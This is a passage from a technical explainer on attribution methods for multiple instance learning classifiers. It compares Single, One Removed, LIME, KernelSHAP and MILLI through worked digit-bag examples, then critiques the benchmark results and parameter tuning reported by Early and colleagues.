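For class 3, Single gives both key digits a score of 0, because neither an 8 nor a 9 alone makes a bag class 3. One Removed gives each a score of 1, because the bag is no longer class 3 when either is missing.

For class 1, which requires an 8 and no 9, Single gives the 8 a score of 1. One Removed gives the 8 a score of 0, because the output for class 1 is 0 with or without it. One Removed gives the 9 a score of −1, because deleting the 9 leaves {8, 3}, a class 1 bag, and raises the output from 0 to 1. The scores for class 2 are the same with the 8 and the 9 exchanged.

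Single and One Removed thus each find something the other misses. The best argument for averaging them is that Combined gives every digit the correct sign for classes 1, 2 and 3, which neither method does alone.

Single has a different problem with class 0. It gives the 3 a score of 1 because a bag containing only a 3 belongs to class 0. But an empty bag also belongs to class 0, so the 3 contributes nothing. Subtracting the output for the empty bag from each Single score would correct this. The 3 would then get 0, and the 8 and the 9 would each get −1, as the rule requires. Early and colleagues' formula omits this subtraction, and a trained classifier may not have a meaningful output for an empty bag. After removing every patch from a slide, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues passed the model an array of zeros, which is again an invented replacement.

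One Removed scores are not shares of the prediction. For class 3, they add up to 2, although the output is only 1, because each of the two digits gets full credit for an effect they produce together.

### A bag with two of each

The bag {8, 8, 9, 9, 3} also belongs to class 3. Single scores each digit without the rest of the bag, so it still gives every digit 0 for that class. One Removed now gives every digit 0 as well, because deleting one 8 or one 9 leaves another in the bag, which stays in class 3. Combined averages the two scores, so it also gives every digit 0.

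For the predicted class, all three methods therefore give the 8s and 9s a score of zero, the same as the irrelevant 3. Yet deleting both 8s would change the prediction to class 2, and deleting both 9s would change it to class 1. Zeros were accurate for the earlier classifier that looked for the absence of poison, but here the output depends on four of the five digits. A user who sees only the zeros cannot tell which case applies.

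Single fails because of *interaction*. An 8 counts towards class 3 only when a 9 is present, but Single tests each instance alone. One Removed fails because the two 8s are *redundant*, so when one is removed, the other makes up for it. No weighting of the two scores, including a simple average, fixes either failure.

The attributions for the other classes still contain some information. Single gives each 8 a score of 1 for class 1 and each 9 a score of 1 for class 2, which distinguishes them from the 3. But One Removed no longer gives the 9s a negative score for class 1, because deleting one 9 leaves another. Combined therefore gives the 9s a score of 0 for class 1, instead of the −0.5 it gave in the smaller bag, and no longer shows that they rule the class out.

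Redundancy causes the same problem whenever people score contributors by leaving each one out. In an example from *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three AI agents give the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Any one agent would have been enough, so leaving one out doesn't lower the group's score, and each gets 0. Scoring each agent alone would give all three 14 points, or 42 in total.

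With a trained model, the scores may shrink without reaching zero. *TempShap* (2026) describes a forecasting test in which two inputs are equally noisy copies of one signal. Each copy still helps a little when the other is present, and the scores from leaving out one copy at a time added up to about half of the pair's joint value. The shortfall disappeared when the inputs were no longer redundant. Single patches on slides with redundant evidence may likewise score close to zero.

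Removing several instances at once can reveal the effect of redundant ones. Danese and colleagues first cover large regions of a slide one at a time, so redundant patches in the same region disappear together. They then divide only the regions whose loss lowers the output enough. The procedure needed a median of 176 model calls per slide, far fewer than one per patch. But Danese and colleagues acknowledge that a region can still look unimportant if similar evidence lies elsewhere on the slide, or if the region matters only in combination with a distant one. The search may then never examine the overlooked region more closely.

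For the five-digit bag, adding an 8 to {9, 9, 3} raises the output for class 3 from 0 to 1, which shows that the 8 affects the output. None of the three methods makes this comparison, because they query only bags of one, four or five digits. They query 11 of the 32 possible coalitions here, and 61 out of more than a billion for a bag of 30.

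## Scoring instances by fitting a simpler model

*Surrogate* methods use the medium-sized coalitions that Single, One Removed and Combined leave out. They run the classifier on many coalitions of different sizes, then fit a simple model that predicts the classifier's output from which instances are present. This model's coefficients are the attributions.

### The common algorithm

Write a coalition as a list $z$ of $k$ zeros and ones, where $z_i = 1$ if instance $x_i$ is in the coalition $S$ and $z_i = 0$ if it is not. To explain the output for class $c$, the user takes five steps:

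1. Draw $n$ coalitions from the bag.
2. Run the classifier on each one and record $F_c(S)$.
3. Give each coalition a weight $\pi(z)$, which sets how closely the surrogate has to match the classifier there.
4. Fit the linear surrogate

$$g_c(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \phi_i z_i$$

by choosing the coefficients that minimise the weighted loss

$$L = \sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\big[F_c(S) - g_c(z)\big]^2$$

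5. Read $\phi_i$ as the attribution of instance $x_i$.

An instance gets a large positive coefficient if the output tends to be higher with it than without it, after allowing for the other instances. Each call to the classifier helps estimate all the coefficients, whereas a One Removed query measures the effect of only one instance. But the surrogate has $k + 1$ unknowns, so without further assumptions, fitting it requires at least $k + 1$ different coalitions. The same calls can supply the outputs for every class, though each class needs its own surrogate.

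LIME and KernelSHAP, the best-known methods of this kind, were both developed for inputs of fixed size. Early and colleagues were the first to apply them to bags, where leaving an instance out of a coalition means deleting it from the bag. The two methods differ mainly in how they weight the coalitions when fitting the simpler model.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, or LIME. "Local" means that the surrogate only has to imitate the classifier near the input under explanation. LIME therefore gives more weight to coalitions that resemble the full input:

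$$\pi(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(z)^2/\sigma^2\big)$$

Here $D(z)$ is the distance between the coalition and the full input, and the width $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls with distance. To draw a coalition, Ribeiro and colleagues first pick its size, with every size equally likely, and then pick its members. They also limit the surrogate to $K$ non-zero coefficients so that a person can read it. A technique called Lasso selects the $K$ features, and an ordinary least-squares fit sets their coefficients.

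In one example from the LIME paper, a classifier sorted unseen newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME's explanation of one prediction attributed much of it to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a real pattern in the data that had nothing to do with religion.

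For bags, Early and colleagues measured distance with the L2 norm, whose square is the number of deleted instances. They set the width so that a coalition of half the average bag gets a weight of 0.5. Ribeiro and colleagues' formula then gives a weight of 0.95 to a 30-digit bag with one digit deleted, and 0.26 to a single digit. These weights fall slowly, so small coalitions still have considerable influence on the fit.

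### KernelSHAP and the Shapley value

LIME's weights are a reasonable rule of thumb, but nothing singles them out. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, started from the properties that attributions ought to have and worked back to the weights. They asked for three:

- *Local accuracy*: the attributions and $\phi_0$ add up to the classifier's output for the full input.
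- *Missingness*: a feature that is absent from the input gets no credit.
- *Consistency*: if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every coalition, its attribution does not fall.

Only one set of additive attributions has all three properties, and it is the set of Shapley values. In the notation for bags,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq X \setminus \{x_i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(k-|S|-1)!}{k!}\,\big[F_c(S \cup \{x_i\}) - F_c(S)\big]$$

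The bracketed term is the change in output when $x_i$ joins coalition $S$. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $x_i$.

This formula involves all $2^k$ coalitions, which is too many to run for a bag of 30. Lundberg and Lee proved that a weighted linear regression over the same coalitions gives the same answer, provided that the weights are

$$\pi(z) = \frac{k-1}{\binom{k}{|z|}\,|z|\,(k-|z|)}$$

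where $|z|$ is the number of instances in the coalition. KernelSHAP fits this regression to a sample of coalitions and so estimates the Shapley values.

The empty bag and the full bag have infinite weight, so the surrogate must match the classifier exactly on both. Software can build these two conditions into the equations or, as *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) describes, replace the infinite weight with a large constant such as a million.

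Between those extremes, the weights favour very small and very large coalitions. In a bag of 30, a coalition of one digit has about 40 million times the weight of a coalition of 15. But there are only 30 coalitions of one digit and about 155 million of 15, so the total weight of the one-digit coalitions is roughly eight times that of the 15-digit coalitions. If a user samples coalitions in proportion to their weights, 26% of them will contain either one digit or 29.

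### The bag with two of each, again

For {8, 8, 9, 9, 3}, the exact Shapley values are easy to find. Take the ideal classifier again, which outputs 1 for class 3 if a coalition contains both an 8 and a 9, and 0 otherwise. An 8 raises the output only if the other 8 has not yet joined and at least one 9 has. Adding the 3 never changes anything, so its value is 0 and its position in the order can be ignored. That leaves three coalitions in which the 8 makes the difference: the first 9 alone, the second 9 alone, and both 9s together. With four digits, the formula gives each of these a weight of 1/12:

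$$\phi_8 = \tfrac{1}{12} + \tfrac{1}{12} + \tfrac{1}{12} = \tfrac{1}{4}$$

The same argument with the digits exchanged gives each 9 a value of 1/4. The four values add up to 1, the classifier's output for the full bag. The other classes work out as follows:

| Class explained | Each 8 | Each 9 | The 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | −1/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| Class 1 | 1/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| Class 2 | −1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
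| Class 3 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |

Every sign agrees with the rule that generated the bags. The Shapley values recover what Combined missed because they include the coalitions in which one of the 8s or 9s is decisive. However, four values of one quarter don't show that the digits work in pairs.

The calculation assumes that the classifier assigns an empty bag to class 0. If a trained classifier does not, all the attributions shift by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. The empty bag enters each instance's Shapley value with a weight of $1/k$, so the shift is the change in the empty bag's output divided by $k$. In a bag of 30 digits, the shift is at most about 0.03 if the output is a probability, which could still turn a small positive attribution into a negative one.

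LIME's weights also identify the four digits, but the attributions differ. If a user runs all 32 coalitions, applies the weighting described above and sets no limit on the number of features, each 8 and 9 gets about 0.35 for class 3. The surrogate then predicts about 1.27 for the full bag, although the classifier's output is 1. This is a failure of local accuracy, which Lundberg and Lee criticise LIME for allowing. It does no harm if the user only wants to know which digits matter, but it can mislead someone who reads the attributions as shares of the prediction.

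An earlier paper on the same idea, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), likewise found that the choice between the two kernels significantly changes how a surrogate attributes non-linear effects. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) concludes that attributions are meaningful only relative to such choices and that authors should report them. The survey cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

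### Why MILLI weights coalitions by their content

Early and colleagues objected to using LIME and KernelSHAP on bags for two reasons. First, both methods give all coalitions of the same size the same weight. Deleting ten irrelevant patches from a slide may change nothing, while deleting one tumour patch may change the diagnosis, yet both methods treat the coalition missing only the tumour patch as closer to the full bag. Second, both methods tend to select very large or very small coalitions, so medium-sized ones rarely appear unless the sample is large.

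The second objection depends on how the user samples. Early and colleagues tested a random and a guided version of each method, where the guided version takes the coalitions with the highest weights. For a bag of 30, guided KernelSHAP starts with the 30 single digits and the 30 bags that lack one digit, which are the same queries that Combined makes. Guided LIME starts with the bags that lack one digit, then takes those that lack two. Ribeiro and colleagues' own scheme makes every coalition size equally likely, so the objection to it is much weaker.

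Shapley values give instances equal credit unless the classifier's output distinguishes them, and weights that depend only on coalition size preserve this symmetry. Without it, a method can't guarantee that two identical 8s get equal credit, so treating same-sized coalitions equally is also less of a defect than it first appears.

### How MILLI works

Early and colleagues' own surrogate method is called Multiple Instance Learning Local Interpretations, or MILLI. It first scores every instance with Single and ranks the scores, so that the highest-scoring instance has rank $r = 0$ and the lowest has rank $r = k - 1$. A function $\pi_R$ then turns each rank into a number between 0 and 1:

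$$\pi_R(r) = \begin{cases} (2\alpha - 1)\left(1 - \frac{r}{k}\right)e^{-\hat\beta r} + 1 - \alpha & \text{if } \hat\beta \ge 0 \\[4pt] (1 - 2\alpha)\left(1 + \frac{r-k}{k}\right)e^{|\hat\beta|(r-k)} + \alpha & \text{if } \hat\beta < 0 \end{cases}$$

The user chooses $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, and $\beta$, which can be any number. The formula uses $\hat\beta = \beta$ when $\alpha$ is below 0.5 and $\hat\beta = -\beta$ otherwise.

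In both cases the function equals $\alpha$ at the top of the ranking and approaches $1 - \alpha$ at the bottom. Low-ranked instances are therefore more likely to be included when $\alpha$ is below 0.5, and high-ranked ones when it is above 0.5. Positive values of $\beta$ bend the curve upward between the two ends, which makes coalitions larger, and negative values bend it downward. By Early and colleagues' formula, $\beta = 0$ gives a straight line from $\alpha$ to $1 - \alpha$ whose average is 0.5, although they describe it as giving every instance a probability of 0.5.

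MILLI uses $\pi_R$ twice. To draw a coalition, it includes each instance independently with probability $\pi_R(r_i)$. To weight the coalition in the regression, it takes the average of $\pi_R$ over the members:

$$\pi_M(z, r) = \frac{1}{|z|}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_i\,\pi_R(r_i)$$

The rest follows the common algorithm. Single's scores depend on the class, so the ranking and the coalitions can differ between classes.

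### A worked case

For 4-MNIST-Bags, Early and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.05$, $\beta = 0.01$ and 150 coalitions. In a bag of 30 digits, the function reduces to

$$\pi_R(r) = 0.95 - 0.9\left(1 - \frac{r}{30}\right)e^{-0.01r}$$

which gives these probabilities:

| Position in the ranking | Chance of entering a coalition | Expected coalitions with it | Expected coalitions without it |
|---|---|---|---|
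| Top ($r = 0$) | 5% | 8 | 142 |
| Middle ($r = 15$) | 56% | 84 | 66 |
| Last ($r = 29$) | 93% | 139 | 11 |

The average coalition contains about 16 digits, mostly ones that Single ranked low. Early and colleagues explain that an important instance has a large effect, which is easy to detect, whereas an unimportant one needs more samples. The table supports only part of this explanation. The regression estimates an instance's coefficient by comparing coalitions that contain it with coalitions that do not, so it needs plenty of both. By that standard, the settings work best for digits in the middle of the ranking, and hardly better for the last digit than for the first.

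The settings also affect which combinations the classifier receives. Suppose the bag has one 8 and one 9, and the user wants to explain class 3. Under an ideal classifier, Single gives every digit in the bag a score of 0, including the 8 and the 9, so their ranks are arbitrary. If these two come first, a coalition has only a 0.4% chance of containing both, and most samples of 150 would include one such coalition or none. With none, the output for class 3 is always 0 and so is every attribution. If the two digits come last, the chance is 84%. Equal random sampling would include both in a quarter of the coalitions, whatever their rank.

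A trained classifier returns graded probabilities, so its ranking is not arbitrary in this way, and an 8 without a 9 may still change the output for class 3 a little. MILLI ranked the digits best among the methods Early and colleagues compared, which they credit to coalitions that capture interactions. But an average coalition size of 16 does not ensure that interactions are captured, because the interacting digits must enter a coalition together.

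MILLI's sampling also changes what its attributions mean. An estimator of Shapley values can draw coalitions in any way if it divides each coalition's weight by the probability of drawing it, because the effect of the sampling then cancels out on average. MILLI doesn't make this correction. For the ideal classifier and the same five-digit bag, suppose the tied scores leave the digits in the order 8, 8, 9, 9, 3. With MILLI's sampling at the settings above, equal weights and unlimited coalitions, the attributions for class 3 would be 0.59, 0.73, 0.11, 0.16 and 0. All four key digits still rank above the 3. But the two 8s get different credit even though they are interchangeable, and the 9s get far less than the 8s, only because of the order in which the tied digits were placed.

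### What it costs

Early and colleagues give MILLI's time complexity as $O(Cnk^2)$ for $C$ classes, $n$ coalitions and $k$ instances, compared with $O(Ck)$ for Single, One Removed and Combined. The factor $nk^2$ is the usual complexity of a least-squares fit with $n$ rows and $k$ unknowns, which MILLI repeats for each class. MILLI also needs calls to the classifier. For a 30-digit bag, it makes 30 for the initial ranking and 150 for the coalitions if all classes can share them, compared with 61 for Combined.

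For the colon cancer images, with 264 patches on average and 1,000 coalitions, the fit takes about 70 million basic steps per class, which a computer does quickly. For a slide with 10,000 patches, the fit takes a trillion steps per class even with the minimum of about 10,000 coalitions. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) note in *PolySHAP* that running the model usually takes more computation than the regression, although the regression can matter when the model is small. Slide classifiers that work on stored embeddings may well be small enough for it to matter.

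### How Early and colleagues tuned it

MILLI needs values for $n$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Early and colleagues plotted performance against the number of coalitions and chose an $n$ at which all the methods had more or less levelled off. They chose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by grid search, trying many pairs of values and keeping the best. They did this separately for each dataset, except that they tuned on Tiger, a collection of animal photographs, and reused the result for two similar collections, Elephant and Fox.

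| Dataset | Expected coalition size | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Number of coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-MNIST-Bags | 16 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 150 |
| SIVAL photographs | 13 | 0.05 | −0.01 | 200 |
| Tiger, Elephant and Fox | 3 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 150 |
| Musk molecules | 2 | 0.3 | −1 | 150 |
| Colon cancer images | 2 | 0.008 | −5 | 1,000 |

Coalitions contain about half the bag for the digits but less than 1% of it for the colon images. At the colon settings, the ranking has almost no effect. The formula gives nearly every patch a 0.8% chance of entering a coalition, and even the lowest-ranked patch has only a 1.5% chance. The coalition weights are almost equal for the same reason. MILLI then amounts to an ordinary regression on small random sets of patches, with each patch appearing in about eight of the 1,000 coalitions.

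Early and colleagues do not state which bags they used for the grid search, or which measure they used to choose the best pair. Their evaluation uses two measures. AOPC-R removes instances and tracks the output, while NDCG@n compares the attributions with labelled key instances. For the colon images, they almost certainly used NDCG@n, because AOPC-R required too much computation for bags of that size. The Musk and Tiger datasets have no instance labels, so the search there must have used another measure, presumably AOPC-R.

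If Early and colleagues searched for MILLI's parameters on the test bags, its results are somewhat too good, because the search could fit peculiarities of those bags. Even a search on validation bags would have given MILLI an advantage, since KernelSHAP has no equivalent parameters and they set LIME's width by a fixed rule.

### Choosing settings without instance labels

Most people who need an explanation method for a slide classifier have no labelled patches, and a user who had them could compare them with the classifier directly. Knowledge of the problem gives some guidance on coalition size. Small coalitions isolate the effect of single instances, but larger ones are necessary if combinations of instances decide the label. The SIVAL segments are independent under the labelling rule, yet the search still chose coalitions of 13. Early and colleagues suggest that a classifier may need several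 segments to recognise an object. The right size therefore depends on what the classifier does, which is what the user is trying to find out.

A removal test needs no labels. It takes $k - 1$ calls for each bag and each order of removal, so a user could run it on a few bags for a small grid of settings. But several methods had almost identical scores on the digits, so the test may not distinguish good settings from mediocre ones. A user who tunes on this test also needs a different test to judge the result.

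Another option is to check how well the surrogate imitates the classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the sampled coalitions are enough to estimate this, and that the estimate could help in choosing between types of surrogate. Coalitions that were not used to fit the surrogate give a better test. Comparing settings also requires a common set of test coalitions, because otherwise a setting can score perfectly by sampling only coalitions on which the output never changes, as in the case where the 8 and the 9 never appear together. The choice of common set matters too, since a surrogate that predicts well on nearly full bags may predict badly on small ones. The user therefore has to decide which behaviour the explanation should describe.

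The same difficulty affects LIME. In *AutoLIME and PWA-LIME*, Porcari, Breschi and Formentin say it lacks systematic guidelines for its settings, and they use an optimisation procedure to tune the kernel width automatically. They work with models of dynamical systems, so the procedure would need testing on bags.

The number of coalitions is easier to choose. In *Improving KernelSHAP*, Covert and Lee (2020) derived a version of KernelSHAP that is correct on average for any number of sampled coalitions $n$. Its variance falls in proportion to $1/n$, so halving the typical error takes four times as many coalitions. They use variance estimates to give each attribution an uncertainty and to detect when the values have converged. In a test on census data, repeated 250 times, the original KernelSHAP had almost no bias and a lower variance than their new version, so they recommend the original in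 practice.

These checks measure how close an estimate is to the Shapley values. KernelSHAP is easier than MILLI to use without labels because the Shapley values don't depend on its settings, and more computation brings its estimates closer to them. MILLI's target depends on $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so sampling more coalitions only makes the estimate more precise for the chosen settings.

### Making the estimates cheaper

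Covert and Lee also found that they could get more from each call by running both the coalition they draw and its complement, which contains the instances the coalition left out. Early and colleagues suggest adding this *paired sampling* to MILLI, because at any one setting MILLI draws mostly small or mostly large coalitions.

Pairs are useful partly because Shapley values depend only on the differences between the outputs for coalitions and their complements, a fact that *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) relies on. In the five-digit bag, the coalition {8, 9} and its complement {8, 9, 3} both give an output of 1 for class 3, so this pair contains no information about which digits deserve the credit. The coalition {8, 8, 9} gives 1 and its complement {9, 3} gives 0, which favours the digits in the first. A method that samples coalitions without their complements has to estimate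 these differences from unrelated coalitions.

Fumagalli and colleagues obtained a stronger result while extending KernelSHAP. Their method, PolySHAP, adds terms for groups of instances to the surrogate, such as a coefficient that counts only when both $x_i$ and $x_j$ are present. It then divides each group's coefficient equally among its members to recover the Shapley values. They proved that KernelSHAP with paired sampling gives exactly the same estimates as a PolySHAP model with a term for every pair, without fitting those terms. This avoids fitting many terms for large bags, since 30 digits form 435 pairs and 10,000 patches form about 50 million.

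They also recommend drawing every coalition size equally often and correcting the weights to compensate. In a bag of 30, this doubles the share of sampled coalitions that contain 15 digits, from 1.7% to 3.4%. It partly addresses Early and colleagues' complaint about medium sizes without changing the target. With this scheme, the number of coalitions needed to fit the surrogate to a given accuracy grows only slightly faster than the number of instances.

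A more flexible surrogate can reduce the error further. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) fits decision trees to the sampled outputs, calculates the trees' Shapley values, and corrects for the part of the classifier's behaviour that the trees missed. The method's average squared error was 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's and 3.4 times lower than that of Leverage SHAP, the version of KernelSHAP that draws all subset sizes equally often.

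These methods all fix their sampling scheme in advance, whereas *ShaplEIG* (2026) uses earlier results to choose each coalition. It models the classifier's output with a Gaussian process, which predicts the output for untried coalitions and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It then runs the classifier on the coalition expected to most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values. This can favour coalitions with particular members, as MILLI does, but *ShaplEIG* still estimates Shapley values.

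ShaplEIG's calculations between calls can take hours or days. Rundel and colleagues made these calculations up to 1,634 times faster, with the same accuracy, by modelling only the differences within pairs and updating the statistical model less often. At equal total time, their method had a lower average error than the best fixed schemes when each call took at least a tenth of a second and a few thousand calls were enough. A bag classifier working on stored embeddings may be much faster than that, and a simpler estimator could then make more calls in the same time.

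A few thousand calls are plenty for 30 digits and probably for the 264 patches of a colon image, but they may be too few for a slide. A linear surrogate with 10,000 coefficients, fitted to 3,000 coalitions, has no unique solution unless the user adds an assumption. The user could assume that only a few patches matter, which justifies a sparse fit such as LIME's, but a large tumour would violate this assumption. Alternatively, the user could assume that neighbouring patches act alike and score regions, as LIME scores groups of similar pixels in a photograph. A few hundred regions would be manageable, but the heatmap would be coarser.

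A user who knows how the classifier pools its instances can sometimes avoid sampling. Lundberg and Lee give an algorithm that calculates the exact Shapley values of a maximum of $k$ numbers in about $k^2$ steps. If a classifier takes the maximum of its instance scores, Single recovers those scores with $k$ calls, and the algorithm then calculates the Shapley values from them. For 10,000 patches, the algorithm takes about 100 million simple arithmetic steps. This method is no longer model-agnostic, because it depends on knowing that the classifier takes a maximum.

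## Tests against labelled key instances

Different attribution methods can rank the same instances differently, so users need a way to judge the rankings. If the key instances are labelled, users can check whether a method ranks them where the labels say they belong. Accuracy is a poor measure for this because key instances are rare. A method that called every digit in 4-MNIST-Bags irrelevant would label 92% of them correctly. Researchers who explain graph neural networks had the same problem. According to *BAGEL* (2022), accuracy was too optimistic when the true explanation was small, and some researchers proposed precision instead, which is the share of highlighted parts that belong to the true explanation. For bags, Early and colleagues chose a ranking measure, partly because it can compare methods whose attributions have different scales.

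### A target ranking for each class

For a given class, each instance in a bag is labelled as supporting, neutral or refuting. The target ranking puts the three groups in that order, and the order within a group doesn't matter. In the bag {8, 9, 3, 5} from 4-MNIST-Bags, the target for class 1 has the 8 at the top and the 9 at the bottom. For class 2 the two digits swap places, and for class 3 both rank above the 3 and the 5.

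The measure is called normalised discounted cumulative gain at $n$, or NDCG@n. It looks at the $n$ instances with the highest attributions:

$$\text{NDCG@}n = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} rel(i)/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} 1/\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here $rel(i)$ is 1 if the instance in position $i$ supports the class, 0 if it is neutral and −1 if it refutes the class. The logarithm gives the first position a weight of 1, the second 0.63 and the third 0.5, so mistakes at the top cost most. For $n = 2$ the denominator is 1.63:

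| First position | Second position | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| supporting | supporting | (1 + 0.63) / 1.63 | 1 |
| supporting | neutral | 1 / 1.63 | 0.61 |
| neutral | supporting | 0.63 / 1.63 | 0.39 |
| supporting | refuting | (1 − 0.63) / 1.63 | 0.23 |

In their examples, Early and colleagues set $n$ to the number of key instances, and for the colon images they count only those that matter for the class in question. They must have done the same for the digits, because their best method averaged 0.942. If $n$ counted every 8 and 9 in the bag, even a perfect ranking would score 0 for class 0, which no digit supports, and the average over all classes could not be much above 0.5. Presumably they also left out cases where no instance supports the class, since $n$ is then 0 and the formula is undefined.

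As a result, the measure is a weak test of how a method ranks refuting instances. It penalises a method for ranking a 9 among the top $n$ instances for class 1, but not for ranking it just below them, ahead of all the irrelevant digits.

### The first comparison of methods

Early and colleagues were the first to use NDCG@n to evaluate explanations in MIL. They tested on 4-MNIST-Bags, the SIVAL photographs and the colon cancer images. On each dataset they trained four types of classifier ten times each: one that pools instance scores (mi-Net), one that pools embeddings (MI-Net), an attention model and a graph network. They then compared nine explanation methods. Eight were model-agnostic, and the ninth was the classifier's built-in explanation, such as its attention weights. MI-Net has no built-in explanation.

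These are the average scores over the classifiers:

| Method | 4-MNIST-Bags | SIVAL | Colon images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's own explanation | 0.630 | 0.705 | 0.740 |
| Single | 0.746 | 0.793 | 0.823 |
| One Removed | 0.804 | 0.782 | 0.724 |
| Combined | 0.792 | 0.805 | 0.827 |
| KernelSHAP, random coalitions (RandomSHAP) | 0.819 | 0.789 | 0.701 |
| KernelSHAP, highest-weight coalitions (GuidedSHAP) | 0.792 | 0.800 | 0.827 |
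| LIME, random coalitions | 0.833 | 0.798 | 0.731 |
| LIME, highest-weight coalitions | 0.769 | 0.782 | 0.726 |
| MILLI | 0.942 | 0.808 | 0.786 |
| Accuracy of the classifiers | 0.970 | 0.805 | 0.797 |

MILLI has the highest average over the three datasets, at 0.85, compared with 0.81 for both Combined and GuidedSHAP. Its whole advantage comes from the digits dataset. On SIVAL it leads Combined by 0.003, which is less than the standard error of up to 0.01, and on the colon images it scores lower than three simpler methods.

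GuidedSHAP and Combined have nearly the same scores everywhere, which is no coincidence, since GuidedSHAP starts with the coalitions that Combined uses.

Early and colleagues attribute MILLI's lead on 4-MNIST-Bags to interactions between digits, because the meaning of an 8 depends on whether the bag also contains a 9. The other results fit this account. Random coalitions, which contain many digits, gave better rankings than guided coalitions for both LIME and KernelSHAP, and Single came last among the model-agnostic methods.

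On this dataset, mi-Net computes class scores for each digit separately and averages them, so an 8 cannot affect the score of a 9. If the output were just that average, Single and One Removed would rank the digits identically, but they scored 0.723 and 0.810. A later step must therefore make the digits interact, most likely the conversion of the averaged scores into probabilities. MILLI's lead over Single was about as large for mi-Net (0.943 against 0.723) as for MI-Net (0.947 against 0.722), whose classifier works on the pooled embedding. Some of the interaction that MILLI captures may therefore come from explaining probabilities instead of the scores behind them.

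In the colon images, the label depends on whether any patch contains epithelial cells, so there are no interactions to find. The difficulty is that key patches are redundant. The witness rate is 27.47%, compared with 15.28% for SIVAL and 8.04% for the digits, so a bag that lacks one key patch usually still contains many others, and One Removed detects little. Large random coalitions have the same problem because nearly all of them contain key patches. Single, Combined and GuidedSHAP do well because they show the classifier one patch at a time.

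Pooling makes this worse for One Removed. On the colon images, mi-Net takes the maximum of its patch scores, so One Removed gives zero to every patch except the highest-scoring one and orders those patches arbitrarily. One Removed scored 0.682 on mi-Net, and Single scored 0.845.

The pattern reverses on the graph network, where One Removed scored 0.815 and Single scored 0.786. Both versions of LIME also beat Single. Early and colleagues say that LIME's good results on this network need further investigation. A high witness rate alone does not explain those results, because all four classifiers were given the same images.

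MILLI's 0.786 is lower than one might expect, given that its settings for these images produce coalitions of about two patches. Early and colleagues suggest that MILLI scores lower because it draws only small coalitions, while GuidedSHAP uses both small and large ones. Noise may also contribute, because each patch enters only about eight of MILLI's 1,000 coalitions. The test set has about 20 images and the standard errors reach 0.02, so the gap of 0.041 between MILLI and Combined is only modest evidence of a real difference.

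On SIVAL, the eight model-agnostic methods all scored between 0.782 and 0.808, which gives no good reason to prefer any of them. The segments count independently under the labelling rule, so a more elaborate method can improve little on a simpler one.

### The claim of a 30% improvement

According to the abstract of the 2022 paper, the new methods increase "interpretability accuracy" by up to 30%. This fits the results on the digits if it means percentage points, since 0.942 − 0.630 = 0.312. The relative improvement is about 50%. MILLI's corresponding gains are 10 points on SIVAL and 5 on the colon images, where Combined gains 9.

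The two averages cover different classifiers, because MI-Net has no explanation of its own. This makes little difference, since MILLI averages 0.940 over the remaining three classifiers. The graph network has a larger effect, because its own explanation scored only 0.419 on the digits, against 0.959 for MILLI. Excluding the graph network reduces the gap between the averages from 31 points to 19.

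The results on the colon images contradict Early and colleagues' conclusion that all their proposed methods are more effective than the classifiers' own explanations. One Removed averaged 0.724, below the 0.740 of the classifiers' own explanations, and MILLI scored 0.800, below the 0.845 of mi-Net's own patch scores.

Even the gap on the digits does not mean the classifiers' own explanations missed the key digits. An attention model that always ranked every 8 and 9 above every other digit would get full marks for class 3. In a bag with both digits, though, the 9s count against class 1 and the 8s against class 2. Attention ranks the digits the same way for both classes, so a ranking that raises its score on one lowers its score on the other. Its average would be about 0.7, assuming cases without a supporting digit are left out. The actual attention model scored 0.750. It may therefore have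 ranked the key digits highest almost every time and lost points only because its weights cannot show which class each digit supports.

### Scoring both ends of the ranking

Hense and colleagues introduced a measure, based on the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), that gives refuting instances as much weight as supporting ones. At each supporting instance in the ranking, one calculates the share of instances so far that are supporting. The average of these shares estimates the AUPRC and equals 1 if all the supporting instances come first.

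The two-class version, AUPRC-2, applies this test from both ends. Let $s$ be the list of attributions for a class, let $e_{pos}$ mark the supporting instances and let $e_{neg}$ mark the refuting ones. Then

$$\text{AUPRC-2} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\text{AUPRC}(e_{pos}, s) + \text{AUPRC}(e_{neg}, -s)\big]$$

The minus sign reverses the ranking, so the second term checks whether the refuting instances come last. For class 1 and the bag {8, 9, 3, 5}, the two measures compare as follows:

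| Ranking | NDCG@1 | Supporting half | Refuting half | AUPRC-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 3, 5, 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8, 9, 3, 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 9, 8, 3, 5 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.38 |

NDCG@1 gives the first two rankings the same score, although the second puts the only refuting digit ahead of both neutral ones. AUPRC-2 depends only on order, so a method can score well without producing negative numbers. Single can score well this way if it gives refuting instances lower scores than neutral ones.

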